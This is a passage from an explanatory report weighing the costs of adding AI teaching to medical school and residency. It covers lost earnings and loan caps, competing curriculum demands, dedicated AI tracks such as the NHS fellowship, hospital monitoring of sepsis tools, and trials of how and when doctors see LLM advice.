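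She also loses pay. First-year residents earn $68,166 on average, according to Inspira Advantage's *How Much Do Medical Residents Get Paid* (2026), citing an AAMC survey. The AMA's *Resident physician pay still rising, but growth trails inflation* reports that the survey covered 114,361 residents and fellows. An extra year of school also delays every later raise, including the large one at the end of residency. The loan-comparison site Credible, citing the AAMC and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the median salary of US physicians and surgeons at $239,200.

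The table below follows a doctor through a three-year residency, assuming that she earns the median afterward and retires at the same age either way.

| Year after the normal graduation date | Pay without the extra year | Pay with the extra year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68,166 | $0 | $68,166 |
| 2 | $70,499 | $68,166 | $2,333 |
| 3 | $73,301 | $70,499 | $2,802 |
| 4 | $239,200 | $73,301 | $165,899 |
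| 5 and later | $239,200 | $239,200 | $0 |
| Total | | | $239,200 |

The student's lost pay adds up to one year of a fully trained doctor's salary, and most of the loss comes in the fourth year, when she would otherwise have finished her residency. With tuition, the extra year costs her $282,848 at a public school or $313,861 at a private one, before tax. She can recover the pay by giving up a year of retirement. Grants and scholarships would lower the bill for some students. The AAMC's *Tuition and Student Fees Reports* list published prices, not what students actually pay.

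Many students would struggle to borrow the money for a fifth year of medical school. Since July 2026 the US government has capped federal loans to medical students at $200,000, and the median cost of four years, with living expenses, is already $297,745 at public schools and $408,150 at private ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *10 medical schools where graduates incur the most, least debt* (2025) reports that healthcare groups expect the caps to push graduates away from lower-paid fields such as primary care and paediatrics. Another year of fees would add to that pressure.

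Lengthening medical school by a year to fit in AI lessons would reduce the amount of medical care available to the public. US schools graduate about 30,000 new doctors a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *The ‘Make America Healthy Again’ agenda takes aim at medical schools*. If every school added a year at once, hospitals would go one summer without new residents. After that, each new doctor would treat patients for one year less. If a career, including residency, now lasts 35 years, losing one year would remove about 3% of the country's medical work, and schools would have to train nearly 900 more doctors a year to replace it. AI lessons would have to prevent a great many errors to make up for that loss.

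Most supporters don't ask for an extra year. In the AMA's *Application of Artificial Intelligence in medical education*, Kim Lomis, who leads the association's work on new approaches to medical education, says that AI "doesn't require inserting weeks and weeks of training". The figures above therefore count against a proposal that few supporters make, but they explain why schools look for the hours within the existing years.

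### Hours inside the same years

The University of Saskatchewan recently added four hours of AI teaching for its first-year medical students, University Affairs reports. Hours like these either displace other teaching or take up some of the students' own time. They don't delay graduation, so students pay no extra tuition and lose no earnings.

The price of an extra year gives a rough idea of what that time is worth. Spread evenly over 52 weeks, the public-school figure comes to about $5,400 for a 40-hour week, or $540 for four hours. If a school dropped four hours on kidney disease to teach AI and then wanted them back, the extra time would cost each student roughly $540, which is a small amount if the AI lessons are any good.

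When curriculum committees add material without dropping any, they can easily overlook the time students lose. The timetable gets a little longer, and students fit the same private study into shorter evenings. Each addition looks trivial by itself, so a committee that judges them one at a time may approve ten and take a full working week from its students without deciding to. This gradual loss is a better argument against AI teaching than the cost of a whole year, because schools do add material this way.

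### Other subjects want the same hours

Nutrition has the strongest backing. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has asked medical schools to require at least 40 hours of nutrition education across the four years, or an equivalent level of competence, from autumn 2026, according to HHS's *Nutrition Education*. By June 2026, 73 schools had agreed, according to HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces Historic Development*. Eight national bodies also promised reforms, including the National Board of Medical Examiners and the body that accredits US medical schools. Critics told reporters that the government had pressed schools by threatening to withhold federal money.

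The pledge may change less than it appears to. For *Policy or PR*, Straight Arrow News contacted the first 53 schools on the government's list. Of the 24 that replied, 18 said they already taught at least 40 hours. Four fell short. The lowest, West Virginia University, required 10 hours and offered another 16 to 20 as electives, so it would have to find room for 30 more required hours.

Hours of nutrition teaching are also hard to count. HHS cites a survey in which students recalled 1.2 hours a year, while a 2015 study cited in HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Urges Medical Schools To Add More Nutrition Training* (2026) found an average of 19 hours over four years. A diabetes lecture includes some nutrition, and a dean who needs to reach 40 hours has more reason than a student to count it. Schools facing a similar target for AI could meet part of it by relabelling their statistics classes.

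Ultrasound also takes up teaching hours, as doctors increasingly do quick bedside scans themselves. *Point-of-Care Ultrasound in Undergraduate Medical Education* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the 130 US schools that answered a survey had an approved ultrasound curriculum. Most of those schools required it in the years before clinical placements, when many educators would also like to introduce AI. Genomics and the health effects of climate change compete for time too. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Medical School’s New Climate Change Curriculum Shows Early Success* reports that about 55% of US schools have told the AAMC they teach something about climate. If nutrition, ultrasound, genomics, climate and AI each received 40 hours, they would fill five working weeks.

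In a survey published by the AAMC (2025), 60 schools said they already taught basic AI concepts in required courses. For those schools, the remaining disagreement is about how much more AI instruction to add.

Harvard Medical School found room for climate by adding it to existing courses instead of creating a new one. In the year-end survey, 76% of students agreed that the required material was valuable, which is encouraging but doesn't show what they missed. Lomis recommends the same approach for AI, adding lessons to the teaching on evidence-based medicine, clinical reasoning and communication with patients.

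How easily AI fits into existing courses depends on the topic. A statistics teacher can explain false alarms with a sepsis alert instead of a blood test and lose almost nothing, because the students learn the same arithmetic. A lecture on how a neural network learns does not replace an existing example, so it takes time from other material even if the school puts it in an existing course.

### Lessons that go out of date

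Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the time had come to include AI in medical school, and answered "Maybe…Maybe Not" in their subtitle. Ngo and Nguyen were medical students who had encountered AI as engineering undergraduates and were surprised to find none in their preclinical courses. The group favoured teaching it but listed reasons for a committee to refuse: the curriculum had little or no room, few teachers knew the subject, and many of the medical uses were still hypothetical.

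Their glossary defines machine learning, neural networks, and supervised and unsupervised learning, but not large language models. A student who read it in her first term in 2021 would have graduated in 2025, when many of her classmates were asking ChatGPT about their cases.

Schools are also slow to change their curricula. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta who studies AI in medical education, told University Affairs that most new curricula take three years to develop. If a US school started planning a first-year course in autumn 2026, it would first teach the course in 2029. Those students would graduate in 2033, and the earliest of them would finish residency in 2036. Anything in the course about a particular product would almost certainly be wrong by then.

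Supporters reply that schools should teach principles rather than products. Rohit Singla, a family medicine resident who helped start a student-run AI course at the University of British Columbia in 2019, wants students to learn how to analyse a new tool and recognise when to use it. The paper by Ngo and colleagues gives this reply some support. Its definition of learning from labelled examples is still correct five years later, and so is its warning that algorithms trained on too few patients from minority groups will be less accurate for them. Its sceptical claim that most of the uses were hypothetical went out of date fastest.

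The principles that last longest are also the most general. In 2036, it will still be true that an AI tool can fail on patients unlike those in its training data, but a doctor can use that fact only if her hospital tells her which patients the data covered. Because such principles last, they are a good reason to teach a short course, but they do little to justify a long one.

Medicine also goes out of date, though perhaps not as fast as people claim. Ngo and colleagues repeat an estimate that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days. The estimate comes from a 2011 paper and doesn't show how much of what a student learns has become wrong. Schools have always taught treatments that doctors later abandoned, and they dealt with this by revising their courses. Margaret Lozovatsky, the AMA's vice president for digital health innovations, expects schools to review their AI teaching regularly too,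 and says this will take time and energy. An opponent can fairly count that time against adding AI to the curriculum, since a school must spend it every time the course changes.

### Who would teach it

The shortage of teachers was evident at the University of Arizona's medical school in Phoenix, where Ngo and colleagues asked deans, administrators and curriculum leaders for informal interviews about AI. Very few responded, and all who did had a background in biostatistics or bioinformatics. The study is limited evidence about other schools, but it fits what the AMA hears from medical educators, many of whom feel they lack the expertise to teach AI. Bringing in computer scientists only partly solves the problem, because they may not be able to show students what the concepts mean for a patient.

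Bad teaching about AI could do more harm than none. An instructor who learned about AI from the news might tell students that the tools are infallible or useless, and students would take that belief onto the wards.

The AMA offers seven introductory online modules that a school can use without an expert of its own. Lozovatsky points out that most healthcare organisations have a clinical informatics department, whose staff specialise in bringing software into patient care. These specialists could help design the teaching, but time spent on teaching would leave them less time to check whether their hospital's tools still work, a job they are best placed to do. In 2024, about two-fifths of US hospitals with predictive AI were not monitoring most of their models.

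The experience with ultrasound suggests that a shortage of teachers delays a new subject more than it keeps it out of the curriculum. In *The State of Point-of-Care Ultrasound Training in Undergraduate Medical Education*, an earlier survey of 122 US schools, 63% lacked trained teachers and 54% lacked time, yet 57% already had an approved curriculum. That share was higher in the 2025 survey. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of adding AI, because a doctor who learns to scan a heart can teach that skill for years, while someone who teaches AI has to keep relearning the subject.

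### Leaving the checks to specialists

Doctors rely on many machines that they can't check. A physician who orders a blood test trusts that laboratory staff have calibrated the analyser, and medical schools don't teach her to do it herself. Opponents of adding AI training to the curriculum ask why AI tools should be treated differently.

One medical student told Jebreen, Radwan and colleagues (2024) that AI was a job for specialists, that mastering it would take great effort and a long time, and that this would harm the learning of "the medical skills that I have to master as a doctor". *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine* reports their survey of 349 students in the West Bank and Gaza in 2022 and 2023 and their interviews with 15.

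Few of the students shared this view, and 70.8% of those surveyed wanted AI in the curriculum. But about three-quarters had never been formally taught about AI, so most had little experience on which to base an opinion. Many also seem to have imagined a technical course, since about 69% thought that programming or mathematics would help them understand AI. A course with much of either would take as long as the first student feared. Another student in the interviews wanted the basics "without going into the details that are the specialty of the expert". That request doesn't involve mastering AI, which is what the first student objected to, so the two disagree less than it seems.

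Mamdani thinks students need to know how machine learning models work so that they can judge the evidence behind a tool. He warns that health workers who don't understand the technology can cause harm, and gives the example of the algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for illness and passed over Black patients. But this example supports his view poorly, because it took an audit to reveal the bias, which makes this one of the easiest of the well-known failures to leave to a specialist.

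The argument for leaving checks to specialists is weaker when a tool fails for one patient. A laboratory can test its analyser against a sample with a known result. A specialist who tests a sepsis tool learns how often it is wrong, but she isn't at the bedside to see that a particular patient's blood count never reached the software. The doctor on duty has to notice that, or at least suspect it and ask someone.

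Nutrition offers a useful model for dividing the work between doctors and specialists. Marion Nestle, a retired professor of nutrition at New York University, told NBC News that doctors, who often have only 15 minutes with a patient, need to know how to recognise a nutrition problem, which she says is harder than it sounds, and how to refer the patient to a dietitian. The equivalents for AI would be recognising that a tool may be failing and knowing whom to tell. A school could probably teach both in a few hours. This would satisfy most of the Palestinian student's objection, but it would also concede to supporters of universal teaching that every doctor should learn something about AI.

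### What a school could drop

If AI tools can supply facts on demand, schools might make room by asking students to memorise fewer of them. Amol Verma, a professor of AI research and education at the University of Toronto, told University Affairs that for centuries some of the best doctors were those who could remember the most, and that the internet has made memory less valuable. He would prefer that his patients' treatment not depend on what he happens to remember. He also wants schools to be deliberate about reducing memorisation, and to train students to reason independently before they consult an AI model.

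Which facts a school cuts matters a great deal. A doctor who has forgotten the steps of a chemical pathway can look them up and lose only a minute. A doctor with no idea of the usual dose of a drug won't notice when an LLM suggests ten times too much, so she won't think to look it up. Facts that doctors use as an alarm are therefore poor candidates for cutting, even though a tool can supply them instantly. (How much medical knowledge actually protects doctors from wrong advice is a matter for experiments, as is the loss of skills that they hand over to tools.)

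National exams also limit what a school can cut. US students take Step 1, the first part of their licensing exam, around the end of their preclinical teaching. Until 2022 it gave each student a numerical score, and schools designed their preclinical courses to raise those scores. Ngo and colleagues expected the switch to pass or fail to free some time, though they thought that removing anything to make room for AI might not yet be feasible. Students still have to pass, so a school that stopped teaching facts that the exam still tests would put its students at a disadvantage. Schools could also use any hours the change freed for other subjects or, as Ngo and colleagues mention, for earlier contact with patients.

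There is little evidence that schools have removed material to make room for AI. University Affairs asked 18 Canadian medical schools how they had brought AI into the curriculum. Toronto described seminars on the strengths and weaknesses of AI, Western University described compulsory activities throughout the degree, and British Columbia described first-year teaching on privacy, accuracy and bias. Laval was still deciding what to do. The article doesn't mention any school dropping material, even Saskatchewan, which gave an exact number of new hours. But the magazine asked about AI, so schools had no particular reason to mention what they had cut. The schools that described their nutrition teaching to Straight Arrow News didn't name any cuts either. Neither outlet compared a school's full timetable before and after it added AI, which would show whether that school had removed anything.

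## The case for a dedicated AI track

A school that refuses to cut its core curriculum can still teach AI in depth to some students in their elective time. Advocates of a dedicated AI track would teach every student a small common core of AI material and let a minority go much further. Hospitals would then have a few doctors able to look after the tools that the others use.

In *What do medical students actually need to know about artificial intelligence?*, McCoy, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020) separate what all physicians must know about AI for everyday practice from what some should know to drive innovation. They compare everyday use of AI with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A doctor can use MRI without knowing the particle physics that makes one type of scan look different from another, but she does need to know when a scan would help, how the result could mislead her, and how to explain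 it to a patient. They want every doctor to be able to use, interpret and explain AI tools in the same way. This includes explaining a result even when nobody can trace how the tool reached it, because patients may need to know where the result came from before they consent to treatment.

Their core curriculum leaves out technical details that change quickly, but it isn't tiny. It covers how researchers collect and clean data, the main kinds of machine learning, ethics, and the difference between predicting an outcome and finding its cause. (At Duke, an order for a blood culture may have predicted sepsis, but it didn't cause it.)

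For students who want more, McCoy and colleagues suggest programming, projects with data scientists, visits to companies and joint degrees. Doctors know which clinical problems matter and engineers know which ones a computer can solve, so when they work separately they tend to produce technical solutions to problems that don't matter clinically. At the University of Toronto, where several of the group worked, all students attended lectures on AI before their clinical placements, and those particularly interested could take a two-year certificate called Computing for Medicine.

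The deeper teaching in the paper was meant to encourage innovation, while advocates of a track mostly want supervision. The skills overlap, since someone who has built a prediction model knows many of the ways one can go wrong. But a doctor who trained to invent tools may not want to spend time checking other people's.

### Depth without an extra year

Every medical student at Stanford must complete a scholarly concentration, which Stanford Medicine's *Scholarly Concentrations* describes as 12 units of courses combined with research under a faculty mentor. Of the 17 areas available, the closest to an AI track is informatics and data-driven medicine. Students can take all 12 units in it, or take six and combine them with a subject such as immunology. Apart from one short required course, they choose from the classes that graduate students in biomedical informatics take, according to Stanford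 Medicine's *Scholarly Concentration*. Since every student already spends this time on a concentration, those who choose informatics give up only the other subject they would have studied, and their classmates' training is unaffected.

Since autumn 2025, Stanford has also taught all its medical and physician assistant students how different types of AI work, how clinicians can use them, what law and ethics require, and how to evaluate the output. According to Stanford Medicine's *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, teachers are building this into existing courses, for instance by applying to AI the sensitivity and specificity that students already learn for diagnostic tests.

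Other schools use elective blocks and placements. AAMC's *Medical schools move from worrying about AI to teaching it* reports that George Washington University offers third- and fourth-year students a two-week elective in which they work through fictional cases with AI and assess its accuracy. Two weeks is too short to train a specialist, but a school could link several such blocks. University of Toledo's *Scholarly Pathway* places the foundations in the first two years and applied work in the last two. For specialist training, McCoy and colleagues suggest using the blocks that residents already spend on research or quality improvement. Yale has started an optional AI pathway for its internal medicine residents, according to New India Abroad's *Yale professor Shaili Gupta bridges medicine and AI*.

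Some tracks use students' spare time. The University of South Carolina selects 10 first-year students for an extracurricular track of lectures and projects, which it runs with its engineering college from the second year to the fourth. The University of South Florida's concentration, described in USF Health's *AI in Medicine (aimSC)*, meets once a month for all four years. If it met for an hour 10 times a year, a student would get 40 hours in total, or one working week. A track with so few hours is easy to add, but it may not go much deeper than a good core course.

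### Joint degrees, an engineering school and a fellowship

Several well-known programmes add time or lead to a different job, so they are poor evidence that a track fits inside the normal years. In San Antonio, medical students can leave after their third year to take a master's degree in AI, then return to finish. The degree takes 30 credit hours, with nine in core courses, 15 in a specialty such as data analytics or computer science, and six for a final project, according to Medical Economics' *Program aims to train doctors to apply artificial intelligence to improve diagnostic*. UTSA's *Aaron Fanous among grads of nation's first dual degree program in medicine* (2024) announced the first two graduates. The programme's manager told the AAMC that she eventually expects 10 to 15 graduates a year, but the class of 2027 has four.

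Students who take this route bear the full cost of an extra year. One of them, Christopher Mao, spent his year using AI to turn hard-to-read images of blood vessel walls into pictures that resemble tissue samples. This technique could become a useful tool, but it is closer to McCoy and colleagues' innovation than to monitoring a sepsis alert.

The AAMC also mentions Harvard's PhD in AI in Medicine, which is separate from medical school. It takes graduates in quantitative subjects who have research experience in AI, and Harvard Medical School's *Applying to AIM & FAQs* says the programme is not for applicants without computing skills. Students take two courses on AI in medicine and at least four electives, and try out at least two laboratories, according to Harvard Medical School's *AIM Curriculum*. They also shadow clinicians. Digital Health Insights reports that more than 400 people applied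 for seven places. A hospital could hire a graduate to test its AI tools, but the degree does not qualify graduates to treat patients.

Carle Illinois College of Medicine teaches engineering throughout its four-year medical degree, and a scientist, a clinician and an engineer direct each course together. The school has full accreditation, according to Illinois News Bureau's *Carle Illinois College of Medicine receives LCME accreditation*, so a medical school can evidently teach a good deal of engineering and still satisfy the accreditor. But 58% of the class of 2026 arrived with engineering degrees, as Carle Health's *Carle Illinois College of Medicine welcomes new* (2022) reports, and other schools would have to teach material that many of these students already knew. Engineering is also much broader than AI, and far broader than the supervision of AI tools.

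The NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI comes closest to training clinicians to supervise AI tools. Fellows spend two days a week for a year on an AI project in a British hospital, where they learn to introduce tools safely and evaluate them. The fellowship reimburses their employers for their salaries. It was meant to fit alongside specialist training, but the time doesn't count towards a doctor's qualification, so trainees add the equivalent of nearly five months of full-time work to the end of their training.

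| Programme | Length | Time added to medical training | Places | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informatics concentration, Stanford Medicine | 6 or 12 units | None | No stated limit | None reported |
| MD with master's in AI, UT Health San Antonio | 5 years | 1 year | 2 in the class of 2026, 4 in the class of 2027 | First 2 graduates in 2024 |
| AI in Medicine PhD, Harvard Medical School | Funded for 5 years | Separate from medical training | 7 | None reported |
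| Engineering-based MD, Carle Illinois College of Medicine | 4 years | None | 59 in the class of 2026 | First class entered residency in 2022 |
| NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI | 12 months at 2 days a week | About 5 months for doctors in specialist training | 32 competitive posts in 2025–26 | All 11 of the first fellows would do it again |

The evidence in the last column is the weak point. Getting into residency shows that Carle Illinois graduates can practise medicine, and fellows' satisfaction shows that the fellowship is worth applying for, but neither shows whether hiring these people would make a hospital's patients safer.

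Health Innovation Network's *Fellowship in Clinical AI* (2023), an outside evaluation of the fellowship, followed the first 11 fellows through focus groups and interviews, and also interviewed seven of their nine supervisors. Supervisors and project staff disagreed about how much the hospitals gained. Some thought the fellows were the main or only beneficiaries, while others said fellows had added a lot, for example by using their clinical judgment to check a tool's output. Several fellows had hoped to follow a tool from initial idea to use on patients, but few projects move that fast. Monitoring comes at the end, so a fellow who spends the year on one project could easily miss the work that matters most for supervision. The evaluators recommended giving each fellow several projects at different stages.

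### What the graduates would do

When a hospital is thinking of buying a sepsis score, a track graduate could start by asking the supplier how the score performed in hospitals with similar patients and which measurements it needs. If the answers were good, she would run it on the hospital's past records before any colleague saw an alert, and use the results to decide how high a score should trigger one. Hospitals can't safely copy this threshold from each other. With Epic's second sepsis model, for instance, using the University of Michigan's threshold at Emory would give staff many more alerts, and using Emory's at Michigan would miss many patients with sepsis.

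Once the tool was in use, she would count its missed cases and false alarms every month, look for groups of patients in whom it did worse, and pass on what she found. A message telling the emergency department that the absence of an alert means nothing until the blood count is back could prevent more mistakes than a lecture on neural networks, and it would reach people who had never taken an AI course.

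Hospitals plainly need somebody to monitor their AI models, since many leave most of them unmonitored. It is less clear that a doctor has to do it. A data analyst can count missed cases, but may need a clinician to identify which cases the tool should have caught and which alerts came too late to be useful. In the evaluation, people from every group said the NHS fellowship should produce clinicians who help good tools spread, rather than technicians.

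The work also takes time. If a hospital hires a track graduate as a full-time cardiologist and gives her no hours for AI, it will get little use from her AI training.

### How much programming a track needs

Until recently, a doctor who wanted to test an AI tool on her hospital's records needed an engineer or considerable programming skill. *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) suggests that LLMs have lowered this barrier. In the trial, 64 junior ophthalmologists had two weeks to complete a project on identifying cataracts automatically, with minimal help from engineers, and half of them could use ChatGPT-3.5. Of the 32 doctors with ChatGPT, 28 (87.5%) finished, compared with eight (25.0%) of the 32 without it. Twenty-two doctors in the ChatGPT group finished without any help from engineers, compared with one in the other group.

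After a two-week break, the researchers asked the 28 doctors who had succeeded with ChatGPT to complete a new project without any LLM, and 41.2% managed it. That percentage matches seven out of 17 but no whole number out of 28, so some of the doctors probably didn't take part. Some had apparently learned enough to work alone, but more than half of those counted had not. In a survey, 42.6% of participants said they feared repeating information without understanding it.

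These results are a good reason not to fill a track with programming lessons or turn away applicants who can't code. ChatGPT-3.5 is now several generations old and current models write much better code, so this reason is probably stronger now. But the doctors in the comparison group had little help of any kind, so the trial shows only that ChatGPT was better than very little support. It did not compare ChatGPT with a good course. The doctors' task was also to finish a cataract project, which is different from finding out whether a tool is safe.

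Even when an LLM writes the code, a track would still have to teach clinicians to check which patients were counted. In an invented example, a doctor asks an LLM to write a program that measures how well a sepsis tool works on 100 past patients with sepsis. The tool gave a warning for 42 of them. Thirty of the 100 had no blood count, so the tool produced no score for them, and the program drops their records as incomplete. It runs without an error message and reports that the tool caught 42 of 70 patients, or 60%, when the true figure is 42%. The doctor can find the mistake without knowing how to write the code, but she has to ask why the total is 70. A track could use the hours it saves on programming to teach clinicians to ask questions like that one and to decide which patients belong in a test.

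The NHS fellowship similarly doesn't require coding experience, although some of the first fellows expected to become programmers and some of their supervisors expected them to be programmers already. Several fellows later concluded that learning to write algorithms would not have been the best use of their year. They did value a basic technical understanding, because it helped them recognise credible tools and talk to developers.

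### When the specialist isn't there

The obvious weakness of a track is that its graduates will usually be elsewhere when a colleague accepts wrong AI advice. If one in 20 of a hospital's doctors has taken the track, a night shift of 20 doctors will include one graduate on average. If the rota ignores who has taken it, more than a third of nights will have none. Colleagues could phone a graduate at home, but only if they suspected an error, and a doctor who has just accepted a wrong diagnosis thinks it's right.

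Suppose that the hospital's tools give wrong advice 1,000 times a year, spread evenly among its doctors. Suppose also that doctors with no AI teaching catch half of their errors and that track graduates catch all of theirs, which is a generous assumption. The table also gives the results if the specialists remove a fifth of the errors by choosing and adjusting the tools better, and if a common core raises the share that other doctors catch from 50% to 60%.

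| Arrangement | Wrong outputs that reach doctors | Wrong outputs that doctors accept |
|---|---|---|
| No AI teaching | 1,000 | 500 |
| Track graduates check only advice on their own patients | 1,000 | 475 |
| Track graduates also improve the tools | 800 | 380 |
| Common core for everyone, no track | 1,000 | 400 |
| Common core and track graduates who improve the tools | 800 | 304 |

The specialists' vigilance prevents only 25 errors, so they add little as bedside checkers. Improving the tools prevents another 95 because every doctor benefits, including those on duty at night. These figures are all invented, so the near tie between the track and the common core means nothing. The track would be far better if the core had no effect on how many errors doctors caught, while the core would be far better if the specialists had no say over which tools the hospital bought.

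A dedicated track works for tools that the hospital controls. A specialist can test a sepsis score, change its threshold or have it switched off, but she can't adjust a chatbot that a resident opens on his own phone. She can warn him about it and suggest a better one, but he then has to rely on what he learned in the common core. If doctors turn more to general-purpose LLMs for advice, a track can provide less of the supervision they need.

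One in 20 is also far more than anyone is training now. In the United States, it would mean training about 1,500 of the roughly 30,000 doctors who graduate each year. Extracurricular tracks with 10 places each might approach that share if every school had one, but joint degrees with four students each will not.

### Who gets to choose it

Most of these programmes turn people away. In 2025–26 the NHS fellowship had 235 eligible applicants for its 32 competitive posts. The George Washington elective can take 40 students a year, and its organisers expected to defer some. An extra year, as in San Antonio, also favours students who can afford to delay earning.

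Ejaz, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and medical education*, surveyed 128 medical students from 48 countries in 2020. They found that 95% wanted to learn the basic principles of AI and 61% wanted to learn to code, but only 15.6% had any coding experience. At least 45% therefore wanted to learn to code but had never tried it, and a track that selected students for their programming skills would exclude them. The researchers recruited most of the students at an international meeting in Rwanda, so the survey probably overstates how many ordinary students would sign up. It still suggests that many students who want an AI track are not yet equipped for one.

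Supporters of universal teaching object that optional courses attract students who already like technology. This matters less for a dedicated track, because it doesn't need reluctant students and the common core reaches everyone else. A more serious risk is that the specialists all come from similar backgrounds and large teaching hospitals, and so fail to notice when a tool performs poorly for patients they seldom see.

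Programme designers can widen access. Stanford's concentration uses time that every student must spend on a concentration anyway. The NHS fellowship pays its fellows' salaries, and it opened applications to nurses, midwives, pharmacists and allied health professionals with its third group. Including nurses could be valuable in hospitals like Duke, where nurses see the alerts before doctors do. Access still depends on where people work, because regional bodies decide which staff they will fund. Digital Health's *Clinical AI fellowships to bring clinicians and industry together* reports that clinicians in some areas can't get funding, and that a company, T-Pro, is paying for two additional places.

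### Small hospitals

Ten of the first 11 NHS fellows worked in London. One supervisor told the evaluators that perhaps two centres, both in London, had enough AI projects to show a fellow every stage, and that projects elsewhere were "very thin on the ground". The fellowship has since spread. Public Services Delivery Scotland supported two fellows in the group that graduated in July 2026, a surgeon and a public health doctor, both still in training. But doctors who learn in large hospitals may well stay in them, and a small hospital with two or three AI tools can hardly justify its own specialist.

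Small hospitals could share a clinician trained on the track. The evaluators recommended looking for fellowship projects that cover a whole NHS trust or a regional health partnership, partly because this would give a wider choice of projects. Sharing would also let hospitals pool their cases. A small hospital has too few to detect a modest change in a tool's performance, however expert its staff. Suppose that it sees 100 patients with sepsis in a year and its tool catches 60. The margin of error on that 60% is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the hospital could not distinguish a fall to 52% from chance. Four such hospitals with the same tool and similar patients would have 400 cases between them, which would cut the margin to about five points.

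However, pooled records can hide a problem at one of the four hospitals, and each hospital may need its own alert threshold. A shared specialist would still need someone in each hospital to tell her if the laboratory starts sending blood counts an hour later than usual, or if the night staff stop reading the alerts.

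## The case for changing the tools and the workplace instead

If a hospital's night staff stop reading its sepsis alerts, the hospital can teach them why the alerts matter or change the alerts. People who prefer to change the alerts usually draw on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They argue that anyone who watches a reliable machine will eventually check it less carefully, however much they know about it, because nearly every check turns out to be unnecessary. They would rather change how and when a tool shows its advice, and who tests it.

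Suppose a tool gives a doctor 20 pieces of advice a shift and is wrong once in 200. She meets one error every ten shifts. If a proper check takes two minutes, she does nearly seven hours of checking for each error she finds. If the tool improves to one error in 1,000, that rises to more than 33 hours. A lecture can convince her that the errors exist but can't give her the time to check for them. At the original error rate, software that marked 10 of every 200 outputs as doubtful would cut the checking to 20 minutes per error, provided the wrong one was among the 10.

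Supporters of universal teaching hope for the same saving from teaching doctors which patients a tool is likely to get wrong. But a doctor may rely on an outdated idea of the tool's weaknesses for years, while a hospital can correct an on-screen mark overnight for everyone on duty. The mark still helps only if it appears on the outputs that are likely to be wrong.

### A traffic light beside the advice

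Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a mark of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians six written patient cases, with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physicians could consult if they wished. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the advice for three of the cases. They randomly assigned each physician to see either the advice alone or the advice with two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating of the advice for that case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

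The interval runs from a negligible effect to one nearly twice the estimate. Syfrah (2026) reproduces the marking plan from the trial's registration, which gives 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable one, and single points for other plausible diagnoses and for findings that support or oppose them. The score is therefore not the share of diagnoses that were right, and a few corrected final diagnoses could produce the same gain as many small improvements in reasoning. Because the 7.6-point gain combines cases with right and wrong advice, it also doesn't show how much came from resisting errors. Half the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so a cue that simply made doctors warier would have raised scores considerably.

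According to the trial's registration, as shown on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to colour-code each recommendation by averaging confidence ratings from three LLMs: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant anything from there to just under 100%, and green meant 100% confidence from all three. Since the advice also came from ChatGPT-5.1, only two of the three raters were independent of the model that gave the advice.

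Averaging can hide one model's low confidence. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and two models were 100% confident, the light would turn red only if the third model's confidence fell below 55%, because (100 + 100 + 55) ÷ 3 = 85. If the third model's confidence were 70%, the doctor would see orange.

Errors are more dangerous when the models share them. Suppose that each model misses one bad recommendation in five. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they fail for the same reason, such as an outdated guideline that all three learned, they could all miss the same 20%. The doctor would then see a high rating on wrong advice, which is worse than no rating because it gives her a reason not to check. Some shared errors are likely, since LLMs learn from much of the same text. The three models also receive the same case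 description, so if the doctor forgot to mention a drug, none of them could account for it.

The planted errors probably made the raters' job easier too. GPT-5.1 judged mistakes that researchers had written into the advice. In ordinary use it would judge its own mistakes, and the reasoning that produced a wrong diagnosis could easily lead it to approve that diagnosis.

### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

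A designer can also change when the doctor sees the advice. A doctor who sees it before thinking about the case may anchor on it, shifting her own judgement towards it. Some teachers ask students to commit to a diagnosis before consulting an AI tool, hoping to prevent this.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting an AI before and after answering a case. The participants were 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine, who used a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a doctor. One group pasted a case into the system and read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's response and decided whether to revise. The system could also list where doctor and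 AI agreed and disagreed, and briefly critique each diagnosis.

Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI and 85% when they consulted it first. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). So the trial doesn't support the idea that doctors make better decisions if they answer first, and it provides some evidence against it.

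One likely reason is that the AI anchored on the doctor's diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently when it was given them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first. Software could avoid this by sending the AI only the case and hiding its answer until the doctor had committed to her own. This would keep both opinions independent and record the doctor's unaided answer, but Everett and colleagues didn't test it.

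When the AI's advice came after the doctors' own assessment, their scores on diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the trial provides little evidence about how either order affects doctors when the advice is badly wrong.

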